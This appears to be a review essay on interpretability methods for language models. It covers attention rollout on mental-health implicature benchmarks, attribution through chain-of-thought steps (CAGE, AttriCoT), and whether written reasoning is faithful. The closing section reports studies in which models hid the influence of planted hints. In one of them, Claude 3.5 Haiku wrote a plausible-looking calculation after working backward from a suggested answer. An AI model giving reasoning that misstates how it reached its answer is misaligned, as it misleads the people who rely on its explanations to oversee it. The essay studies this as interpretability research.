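An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating. Suppose someone asks, "Did you talk to anyone at the party?" and gets the reply "The food was good." The reply suggests that the speaker talked to no one, but the speaker could add "and I met some lovely people" without contradiction.

A presupposition is what a statement takes for granted. "I've stopped expecting my friends to call" takes for granted that the speaker once expected them to, and so does its negation, "I haven't stopped expecting my friends to call." A presupposition often depends on a single word, here "stopped", which a map of the words could highlight, but many implicatures have no such word.

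*PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how listeners infer an implicature by comparing what the speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. The rational speech acts framework, which *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) applies to language models, turns this comparison into a calculation. Suppose the partygoer can give only two replies, "The food was good" and "Yes, lots of people", and that before hearing the reply, the listener thinks it equally likely that the partygoer talked to someone or to no one.

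- Taken literally, "The food was good" leaves both possibilities at 50%, while "Yes, lots of people" makes it certain that the person talked to someone.
- The framework assumes that speakers choose each reply in proportion to how strongly its literal meaning supports the truth. For someone who did talk to people, the two replies have weights of 0.5 and 1, so this person mentions the food a third of the time. Someone who talked to no one always mentions the food.
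- A listener who hears about the food therefore gives "talked to no one" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

The probability rises from 50% to 75% only because the speaker could have replied "Yes, lots of people" and didn't. An attention map has a column for each token in the input, so it has none for the missing reply. At best, it could highlight "talk" in the question and "food" in the answer, whose mismatch starts the inference.

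It is less clear that language models make this comparison. Park and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on its own reasoning about alternative replies. Its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no implicatures rose from 82.7% to 86.5%, compared with 84.3% after the same training without the instruction to compare alternatives. The 2.2-point gap is about as large as its standard error, roughly 2 points, so this is only weak evidence that the comparison itself helps.

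### The PRiME benchmark

PRiME starts from Reddit posts about mental health, written between 2015 and 2018, which Oram and Bhattacharyya cleaned and paraphrased. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, wrote a second text to go with each post. There are three sets of about 1,400 items each:

- Agreement: the second text is a statement by another speaker, and the model decides whether the two speakers agree.
- Implicature: the second text is a hypothesis about the feeling or cause behind the post. The model labels it "definitely true", "definitely false" or "might be true".
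- Presupposition: the second text is a belief that the writer may hold, with the same three labels.

Human annotators checked the items and settled the labels. In the earlier version of the benchmark, a psychiatrist and a psychologist labeled the presupposition items, and retired schoolteachers labeled the other two sets.

The benchmark uses both linguistic terms loosely. Its definition of implicature covers the emotion or cause behind a speaker's feelings "whether expressed implicitly or explicitly". In one example, a model can reject the hypothesis that a person is thriving socially without inferring anything unsaid, because the person's post reports feeling lonely and wanting to talk to people.

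The labels can also be hard to tell apart. Two of the examples given to the models have similar hypotheses. One is that a writer with no friends is likely to feel isolated and anxious, which counts as definitely true. The other is that a writer who wants a friend is likely to feel lonely and want validation, which counts only as something that might be true because the post does not make the wish for validation certain.

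Oram and Bhattacharyya tested 12 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in November 2025. They tried three kinds of prompt: a plain question, a question with a few worked examples, and an instruction to think step by step. For comparison, two master's students did the same tasks. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models, with the prompts in the order listed above.

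| | Agreement | Implicature | Presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 96.3 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| Mistral 7B (v0.3) | 90.3 / 77.5 / 87.9 | 71.6 / 76.4 / 70.6 | 59.0 / 64.2 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.7 / 95.3 / 85.9 | 69.7 / 77.5 / 0.0 | 60.4 / 12.2 / 45.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.9 / 1.2 / 78.0 | 56.8 / 55.2 / 57.8 | 71.2 / 29.4 / 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5 / 24.1 / 35.1 | 48.3 / 15.3 / 52.3 | 35.1 / 39.5 / 28.0 |
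| MentaLLaMA-13B | 94.3 / 59.8 / 96.5 | 39.4 / 62.9 / 37.3 | 35.0 / 40.0 / 0.0 |
| MentaLLaMA-7B | 50.2 / 62.0 / 77.1 | 35.8 / 36.2 / 36.1 | 18.7 / 36.7 / 36.2 |

On each task, at least one model using its best prompt roughly matched the students, but few models did well with all three prompts. Guessing would be right about half the time on agreement and a third of the time on the other tasks, so scores near zero probably come from answers in the wrong format rather than bad judgment. Qwen3 4B, for example, is very unlikely to have lost all its understanding of implicature when told to think step by step.

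The students' results show a problem with the labels. On implicature, their F1 scores were 0.78 for "definitely true", 0.97 for "definitely false" and 0.53 for "might be true". On presupposition, they scored 0.84, 0.85 and 0.30. An implicature in the usual sense is suggested but not certain, so "might be true" fits it best, but the students agreed with the benchmark least on that label.

### The attention experiment

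The attention experiment centers on MentaLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to analyze social media posts about mental health and explain its answers. Standard rollout put most of the weight on the token that opens every text, as expected in a causal model, so Oram and Bhattacharyya switched to first-order attention, which averages attention over layers and heads. They drew one map of MentaLLaMA-7B for each of the three tasks. They also mapped attention in MentaLLaMA-7B, two versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on one implicature item per label.

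The maps of all five models looked similar. Most tokens attended to the tokens just before them, and tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, acted as attention sinks, receiving a lot of attention. In one item, the writer of a post worries about being lazy rather than depressed, and the hypothesis is that the writer is full of self-doubt. A helpful map might have linked "self-doubt" to "lazy". Oram and Bhattacharyya found no links of this kind and concluded that the maps do not capture relationships in meaning.

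They suspect the way they combined the weights, averaging over heads and then summing over layers, and recommend studying the early, middle and late layers separately. The suspicion is reasonable. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Suppose one head gives the link from "self-doubt" to "lazy" a weight of 0.9 and each of the others gives it 0.005. The average is then

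(0.9 + 1,023 × 0.005) / 1,024 ≈ 0.0059

Without the one specialized head, it would be 0.0050, and nobody could see the difference on a map.

Separating the layers into groups would help only a little, because a group of 11 layers still has 352 heads, and the average for the group containing the specialized head would be about 0.0075. Finding such a head would require examining heads one by one or weighting them by their effect on the output, as AT2 does. Separate maps of the late layers would also be hard to read, because a full stop there may contain information about the whole clause before it.

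A map of the whole prompt also mostly shows rows that do not produce the answer. In a 100-token prompt, the causal mask leaves 5,050 weights, of which only 100 are in the last row, where the model computes its answer. The other rows affect the answer only through indirect paths, which first-order attention does not trace. Strong attention to neighboring tokens across the map is therefore weak evidence of which words the answer depends on.

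### A failed method or a failed model

MentaLLaMA-7B is a poor choice for this experiment because it apparently gave nearly the same answer to every implicature item. Its accuracy was about 36% with all three prompts, and with the plain question its F1 scores were 0.53 for "definitely true", 0.01 for "definitely false" and 0.00 for "might be true". About 36% of the items are definitely true. If a model always gives one label, and a share p of the items has that label, its accuracy is p and its F1 score for the label is

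2p / (1 + p) = 2 × 0.358 / 1.358 ≈ 0.53

MentaLLaMA-7B's results match these almost exactly. "Definitely true" was also option A in the prompt, so the model may have favored the first option. Oram and Bhattacharyya attribute its weak performance to the difference in format between the tasks and its fine-tuning data. Whatever the cause, a model that accepts nearly every hypothesis shows no sign of inferring anything from the post. A map without links between the post and the hypothesis could accurately describe such a model.

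The maps of Mistral 7B are better evidence against the method. Version 0.3 answered 71% to 76% of the implicature items correctly, far more than a constant answer would, yet its maps looked much like MentaLLaMA-7B's. If first-order attention showed the inference, the two models' maps would probably differ visibly. However, the maps were compared by eye and covered only three items. If Mistral had a 71% to 76% chance of being right on each item independently, it had a 56% to 64% chance of getting at least one of the three wrong.

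Mistral may also have reached some answers without linking the post to the hypothesis. GPT-5 wrote each false hypothesis when asked for an "incorrect or opposite" one. Since most of the posts express unhappiness, a cheerful hypothesis is usually false, and a model could often reject it from its tone alone. The scores are consistent with this shortcut. With the plain question, Qwen2.5 7B had an F1 score of 0.95 on "definitely false" and 0.08 on "definitely true". A model using this shortcut could answer with little attention to particular words in the post.

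The prompts used for the maps also differ from the ones behind the accuracy scores. For the maps, the task was to decide whether the post entails the hypothesis, with the options "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". A model's accuracy on the scored question may not carry over to this one. This wording is also a poor fit for implicature. A statement does not entail what it merely suggests, so the correct answer for a real implicature would be "neutral".

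Finally, the experiment did not delete or change any words, so the maps could not be checked against an independent measure of which words influenced the answer. Even a strong link between "self-doubt" and "lazy" would have needed that check. The maps give some reason not to expect first-order attention to reveal an inference, but they do not show that the models made one.

### Attention maps and human highlights

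Attention maps were popular in research on mental-health text before PRiME, and they still are. *AttentionDep* (2025) offers an attention-based model as an explainable way to assess depression severity. *WellXplain* (2023) is a dataset of Reddit posts in which annotators highlighted the passages behind each label. The paper suggests that attention could pick out words such as "loneliness" and "isolated" in a post about social life.

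Mohammadi, Raff and colleagues (2024), in *WellDunn*, tested this hope against the highlights in that dataset. Their models sorted 3,092 posts by aspect of wellness: physical, intellectual and vocational, social, or spiritual and emotional. For each post, the researchers took the four tokens with the most attention and counted a match if these overlapped with the highlighted passage by at least half. They trained the smaller models with a standard loss function and with one that lets a model abstain when it is unsure. The table shows how well the predictions correlate with the correct labels (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and the share of posts that match.

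| Model | Correlation, standard loss | Matches | Correlation, loss with abstention | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 0.76 | 26% | 0.80 | 28% |
| BERT | 0.79 | 21% | 0.79 | 26% |
| XLNet | 0.78 | 3% | 0.80 | 23% |
| MentalBERT | 0.80 | 16% | 0.79 | 16% |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0% | 0.81 | 5% |
| LLaMA | 0.56 | 0% | – | – |
| MedAlpaca | 0.59 | 0% | – | – |

RoBERTa predicted the labels as well as any other model, but its attention almost never matched the highlights. XLNet's matches rose from 3% to 23% with the other loss function, while its predictions hardly changed. How closely these models' attention matches the highlights is evidently a poor guide to how well they predict the labels.

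Even the best figure, 28%, may be little better than chance. The posts average 112 words and the highlighted passages about 25. If a match means that at least two of the four tokens lie in the passage, four words chosen at random from an average post would match about 22% of the time. In that case, the most attended tokens in RoBERTa and LLaMA, which had match rates of 0%, were probably ones that no annotator would highlight, such as punctuation or the marker at the start. If a match means that the four tokens cover half the passage, a 25-word passage could never match.

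Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that models whose attention has low overlap with the highlighted words may be right for the wrong reasons. That conclusion holds only if attention shows what the models relied on, and the study did not test this by deleting words. A model could rely on exactly the highlighted words while most of its attention goes to a full stop.

In *Detecting and Explaining Crisis*, Kshirsagar, Morris and Bowman (2017) trained a small recurrent network with one attention layer to find posts by people in crisis. They compared phrases built around its most attended words with phrases that human annotators had marked in 200 posts. The word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.406. LIME, which repeatedly hides words from the input and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, scored 0.536 on the same network. A linear model that used only single words scored 0.396.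 Since LIME estimates influence by changing the input, its better match suggests that this small network relied on the marked phrases more than its attention indicated.

The more favorable evidence for attention consists mainly of examples. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (2022) gives the example of a user with 16 posts. Equal attention would give each post a weight of 0.0625, but a post about starting antidepressants received 0.202, and posts without signs of depression received little. In *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations*, Roy, Zi and colleagues (2023) found that the highlights on a depression post were meaningful but did not correspond to the concepts clinicians use in diagnosis. Their own method matches passages of up to three sentences to the items of a clinical questionnaire. Users agreed with its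 explanations 70% of the time, compared with 47% for other methods, but this agreement is evidence that the explanations are plausible or useful, not that they are faithful.

Some recent clinical studies test the faithfulness of other kinds of explanation. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) uses deletion and insertion tests to evaluate integrated gradients scores for a model that detects dementia from language. Integrated gradients add up gradients as the input changes step by step from a neutral baseline to the real text.

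Other researchers look for symptoms in the model's vectors rather than its attention. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, found directions in the residual stream of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that rank texts by symptom in the same order as clinicians do. A single direction in layer 21 scored a depressive text higher than a non-depressive one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This method examines what information the vectors contain, which attention maps leave out. It does not by itself show that the model uses that information when it answers a question.

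### A paired-cue test

A better test of attention maps on implied meaning would use posts that differ in a single cue. Here is a mild example, with the hypothesis "The writer spent the evening alone":

"I cooked for five friends on Friday. At midnight, all of the food was left."

Replacing "all" with "none" reverses what the post suggests. Neither version contains a word for loneliness, and both have the same length and grammar. In a second pair, "just myself" replaces "five friends", which makes the amount of food left nearly irrelevant. The probabilities in the table are invented.

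| Cooked for | Food left | Expected answer | Model's probability of "alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five friends | All | Probably alone | 0.90 |
| Five friends | None | Probably not alone | 0.10 |
| Just myself | All | Probably alone | 0.95 |
| Just myself | None | Probably alone | 0.95 |

Swapping "all" and "none" changes the probability by 0.80 when the writer cooked for friends and not at all when the writer cooked for one, so a faithful map should give the cue a high score in the first pair and a low score in the second. A method that mainly reflects grammar or position would give it about the same score in both. This matters for first-order attention because the maps that Liang and colleagues studied mainly encoded syntax.

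The researchers should first check that people agree on the expected answers, given how often the students in PRiME disagreed with its "might be true" labels. They should then keep only the sets in which the model answers correctly for all four posts. A model that always answers "alone" would be right on three posts in each set, so it would score 75% without getting any complete set right. This requirement would exclude MentaLLaMA-7B if the model behaved as it did on PRiME. It would also exclude a model that judges only the tone of the hypothesis, because the hypothesis is the same for all four posts.

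Suitable models are available. After Park and colleagues trained it, Qwen3 14B came within one percentage point of the human estimates on three tests of implied or indirect meaning. In *On the Same Wavelength?*, the largest models were close to human accuracy at guessing what a clue meant, but smaller ones were not. Several of these models have public weights, so researchers can extract their attention matrices.

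The maps should use the same prompt as the scored answers, and the scores should come from the last position. Blank-out would then provide the comparison for every word in the post. Swapping "all" for "none" avoids blank-out's unnatural placeholders, so the effect of the swap can be used to check blank-out itself. If blank-out also shows little effect for a cue that changes the answer by 0.80, it is not a reliable comparison for that post.

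Each post in the example has 15 words, so a random ranking would put the cue among the top three 20% of the time. With 200 sets of posts, chance would rarely move that rate by more than about 6 percentage points, so a method that succeeded 30% of the time would clearly be better than random. The method should also beat simpler scores, such as last-layer attention or a ranking by position alone. Including AttnLRP would show whether a method that works well elsewhere can find the cue.

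The design also offers a more direct way to follow up Oram and Bhattacharyya's advice about layers. Because the paired posts line up word for word, researchers can patch one vector at a time from the "none" run into the "all" run and see whether the answer changes. If both versions of a post have 15 tokens and the model has 32 layers, this takes 480 runs per pair. The results would show which tokens hold the information that decides the answer at each layer, including whether it has moved from the cue to a full stop.

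The next step would be to test longer posts by real users. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) provides social media posts in which mental health professionals marked the passages that indicate depression and the symptoms they point to. Comparing attention maps with those marks could measure plausibility, and editing the posts could measure faithfulness. If a model answers the paired posts correctly and both the exchange and blank-out identify the cue, but its attention map does not, the error is in the map.

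## Whether knowing the influential tokens explains the reasoning

An attention map that passed the paired-cue test would correctly show that a model's answer depended on "all" or "none". But someone who asks why the model concluded that the writer was alone usually wants a full explanation, which would also cover what the model computed from those words and how any intermediate conclusions led to the final one. Neither follows from token scores, so the fourth premise, that knowing the influential tokens explains the reasoning, is false.

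### Equal scores, different reasoning

In the earlier exchange, one person asks, "Did you talk to anyone at the party?" and the other replies, "The food was good." Suppose model A is asked whether the second speaker talked to anyone, and answers "no" with a probability of 0.8. Model B is a copy of model A, except that the two rows of its final matrix that produce the scores for "yes" and "no" are swapped. It therefore answers "yes" with a probability of 0.8.

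The two models reach opposite answers, but every attention weight is the same in both, so rollout, flow and first-order attention give them identical maps. Blank-out also gives them the same token scores. If blanking out "food" lowers model A's probability of "no" from 0.8 to 0.5, it lowers model B's probability of "yes" by the same amount.

A user can tell A and B apart by reading their answers. A bigger problem is that two models can give the same answer and have all the same token scores while reasoning differently. The table gives invented probabilities of "no" for two more models.

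| Words left in the text | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| "talk" and "food" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only "talk" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only "food" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Model C raises the probability of "no" when it detects a mismatch between a question about talking and a reply about food, so it needs both words. Model D adds 0.3 to that probability for each word separately and never compares the question with the reply. Only model C does anything like working out an implicature. Yet blanking out either word lowers the probability by 0.3 in both models, and only blanking out both words at once distinguishes the models.

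The difference could lie entirely in a feed-forward block. An attention layer could bring information about "talk" and "food" to the last position in the same way in both models, and then one model's feed-forward block could detect the combination while the other's adds up the cues. Rollout has no term for these blocks, so its maps for the two models would be identical even if its scores measured influence perfectly.

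### Knowledge that is not in the text

Inferring that the partygoer talked to no one also takes background knowledge that neither sentence contains, such as that people who avoid a question often have an unwelcome answer to it. If a model has this knowledge, it is stored in the parameters, perhaps those of the feed-forward blocks, and no column of an attention map corresponds to it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a simpler case of missing information in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas, a word the prompt doesn't contain.

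To see whether the model does the same, the researchers built a substitute for its feed-forward blocks out of 30 million features, many of which are active only for a recognizable concept. They then traced which active features influenced which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step inference. A token map would probably highlight "Dallas" whether the model relied on the inference or the shortcut.

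Circuit-level methods like the one Lindsey and colleagues used address what the model computed, which token scores leave out, but they are far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present mostly their successes. Their method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why an attention head attended to one word and not another.

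### Catching reliance on an irrelevant word

The best defence of token scores is that even a partial explanation can expose a fault. Suppose the scores show that a model screening posts for depression relies on the words "sent from my phone" at the end of a post. Something is clearly wrong, even if we don't know what the model computes from those words.

This is a good argument for accurate token scores, since a high score on an irrelevant word is a warning. But high scores on sensible words don't show that the reasoning is sound, as models C and D illustrate. The argument also depends on the third premise. Rollout drifts toward the first tokens in causal language models, so it could easily miss a phrase at the end of a post, and it would keep falsely flagging the marker at the start.

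Methods with stronger theoretical support can fail here too. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's own function.

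Even for a model with a single input, a score that satisfies completeness doesn't show whether a slightly larger input would raise or lower the output. Suppose two models both output 0 at a baseline input of 0 and 1 at the actual input of 10. Completeness requires the score to equal the change in output, so it is 1 for both models. But one model's output may be rising at 10, while the other's peaked at 5 and is falling.

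Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks. For any two ways a model might behave near an input, there are two models that behave in those ways but get the same scores from a complete and linear method. Without further assumptions, a user of such a method can't be sure of doing better than random guessing, even when trying only to tell whether the model is sensitive to a suspicious feature.

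The theorem doesn't cover rollout, whose scores add up to 1 instead of to a change in the output, but models A and B show directly that the same rollout map can occur with opposite effects. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model many times. For the depression screener, that means removing or rewording "sent from my phone" in a few hundred posts and counting how often the answer changes. An attention map might help in choosing which phrase to try first.

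### Applying rollout's idea to written steps

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. At least some of the intermediate conclusions then appear in the text as tokens, which attention rollout and related methods can score.

The usual approach to attribution scores the prompt tokens for each token of the answer, adds up the scores, and discards any influence that came through the model's written steps. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, developed a method called CAGE to restore that influence. Like rollout, it follows paths, but between pieces of text instead of between layers.

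CAGE starts with any method that scores how much each earlier sentence directly influenced a generated one. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total, so that the scores behind every generated sentence sum to 1. Walker and Ewetz cite rollout as a precedent for this normalization. If A is the resulting table, with empty rows for the sentences of the prompt, the total influence is

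Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

A contains the direct influence, A² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate step, A³ through two, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because influence runs only from earlier text to later text.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences and the model writes two steps, the second of which is the answer.

| Generated text | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Step 1 |
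|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Step 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Judged by its direct scores, step 2 draws three times as much on sentence 2 as on sentence 1. But most of its influence comes from step 1, which relied mainly on sentence 1. The totals are

- Sentence 1: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58
- Sentence 2: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42

so sentence 1 now ranks first. In terms of a random walk, the walk goes back from the answer through the written steps and stops as soon as it reaches any sentence of the prompt. For this reason CAGE doesn't share rollout's inevitable drift to the first token, although it would inherit a bias toward early text from the scores it starts with.

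CAGE does share the weakness of the second premise. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.8 and 0.2 assumes that step 2 uses the contents of step 1 in the same proportions in which step 1 drew on the prompt. If step 2 used only the part of step 1 that came from sentence 2, the correct totals would be 0.1 and 0.9. Also, because every row is normalized to sum to 1, even if the model barely used the text and took the answer from memory, the graph can't show that the written steps had little effect on the answer. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not as a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

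### How well CAGE works

They tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The three datasets were:

- Facts: the model repeats three of nine Wikipedia claims, and the explanation covers two of them.
- Math: word problems of at least three sentences, with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted as distractors.
- MorehopQA: questions about long passages that require several steps, such as counting letters in the first name of a film's director.

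The researchers applied CAGE to five base methods. Three replace sentences and measure the effect on the output. The other two are integrated gradients alone and integrated gradients multiplied by attention weights, which they sum over all layers and heads.

The headline result, an average improvement of 40%, comes only from the Math dataset and a measure called attribution coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With four relevant sentences, for example, an equal share is 25%, so a sentence counts as covered if it gets between 12.5% and 37.5% of the total. The table averages the published results over the four models.

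| Base method | Coverage with direct scores | Coverage with CAGE | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.445 | 4% |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.356 | 0.388 | 7% |
| Context length probing (change in all next-token probabilities) | 0.411 | 0.472 | 15% |
| ReAGent (replacements from another language model) | 0.252 | 0.451 | 84% |
| Perturbation (replacement with end-of-text markers) | 0.230 | 0.431 | 90% |

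Nearly all of the 40% comes from two of the three replacement methods. The measure is also too easy to satisfy. In the main Math example, distractors alternate with relevant sentences. If four relevant sentences have three distractors between them, a map that scores all seven equally gives each about 14% and gets perfect coverage, even though it uses no information about the model. Like overlap with human highlights, coverage is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

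Deletion tests on the prompt sentences are better evidence. CAGE beat the direct scores in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% on Facts and MorehopQA and 16% on Math. So tracing influence through the written steps seems to improve the ranking of prompt sentences, though by much less than 40%.

Adding attention to integrated gradients did little to help CAGE. On the main deletion measure, CAGE did better with integrated gradients alone than with the attention product in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tied in one. In a smaller test on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, CAGE improved the attention product's score only from 0.335 to 0.332 (lower is better), and the perturbation method's from 0.179 to 0.139. The experiments don't include attention without gradients, so they give no direct evidence about plain attention weights as a base for CAGE.

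### Measuring influence between steps

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the influence of each step by rerunning the model. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the question and the model's response into units, such as sentences or steps. It removes one unit at a time and runs the model on the remaining text without generating anything new. For each later unit, it records the probability the model now assigns to the original words.

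AttriCoT then fits a linear model to the results:

average log-probability of a unit ≈ constant + sum of the scores of the earlier units still present

When each run removes one sentence of the question or one step of the response, the score for a later step is the resulting drop in the average log-probability of that step's tokens. If removing step 3 lowers the average for step 7 from −0.2 to −0.9, step 3 has a score of 0.7 for step 7. Each run measures the effect of a removal on every later step, so a question of 10 sentences and a response of 90 steps need about 100 runs.

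The researchers tested AttriCoT on five datasets: two of math problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH500) and one each of graduate-level science questions, questions from many subjects, and logic puzzles. The responses came from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning models. For each step, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the step's log-probability fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for GSM8K; higher is better.

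| Method | DeepSeek-trained Llama 8B | DeepSeek-trained Qwen 14B | DeepSeek-trained Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Thought Anchors (better version) | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking a language model to rank the steps (best result) | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Attention-based (better version) | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

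Thought Anchors, the closest competitor, masks each sentence and measures how much the whole next-token distribution changes. AttriCoT beat it by 3% to 19% on GSM8K, and in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset overall. The two nearly tied in the exception, Qwen3 8B on the logic puzzles. Some of AttriCoT's lead may come from the test, which removes units and measures log-probability, as AttriCoT does.

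Wei and colleagues designed the attention-based method to save computation. It sets the attention weights on a unit to zero in one layer and uses a shallow network to estimate the effect on the output. It scored so far below AttriCoT that they didn't try it on the other four datasets. This is another case in which a shortcut based on attention weights did much worse than rerunning the model, though it isn't a test of rollout, which changes nothing in the model.

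AttriCoT measures a unit's direct influence by removing it and leaving all the other text in place. If the model has already copied a number from the question into step 1, removing the question may hardly affect the answer, because the number is still in step 1. CAGE would trace the answer back to the question through step 1. The two could be combined, since CAGE starts with direct influence scores of the kind AttriCoT produces.

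Neither method shows how a step uses the steps before it. Wei and colleagues found that reliance on the question was high at the start of a response, then fell, and rose again in the middle or later part. They suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer against it. This is plausible, but a model that had lost track and started over might produce the same rise, and the researchers leave the matter to future work. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) similarly criticizes perturbation methods in general for finding influential parts without modelling how the reasoning fits together.

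### Whether the written steps are the reasoning

The text of a reasoning step is a poor guide to its importance. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had models continue their own responses 50 times from each step and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one response to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first self-check did not change the probability of its final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps by reading such responses did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible.

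The model's internal activations may be more informative. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* that important steps can be identified better from these activations than from the written tokens.

Sometimes a model's answer hardly depends on the reasoning steps it writes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. On GSM8K, only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. The figure was 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

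Part of that range could come from using different corruptions on different datasets, but Jia and Mu also tested the same corruption on two datasets. Corrupted numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. The model apparently depends on its written steps mainly when a problem is hard for it. A correct answer after corruption doesn't prove that the original steps were unnecessary, since the model may detect the error and correct it, but it explicitly did so in only 1.6% of cases on GSM8K.

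Written reasoning can also be complete even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. Yang gave a separate verifier a model's written solution steps, without the original problem, and had it try to carry them out. On GSM8K, the verifier reached the right answer for 98% of the problems that the first model had solved. The steps therefore contained a working solution, but the test can't show that the first model used it.

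The clearest failures come from experiments in which researchers slipped a suggested answer into the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints toward a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted option. The models acknowledged the hint's influence in 70% of these cases, with individual rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend on how the responses are classified. A second procedure gave 83% for the same cases, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this study, nearly twice the earlier figure. By either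 count, a substantial share of the explanations left out something that had changed the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and told it that someone had worked the problem out and got 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, giving the cosine as 0.8 and multiplying it by 5. The circuit they observed inside the model showed that it had worked backward, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to find a value for the cosine that would fit.

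Token scores could help in this case, since accurate ones would presumably highlight the 4 in the prompt, which appears in the written calculation as its result. Young's experiment detects the influence of hints in much the same way, by comparing the model's answers with and without them. This comparison doesn't require attention weights, and it works whether or not the model mentions the influence.
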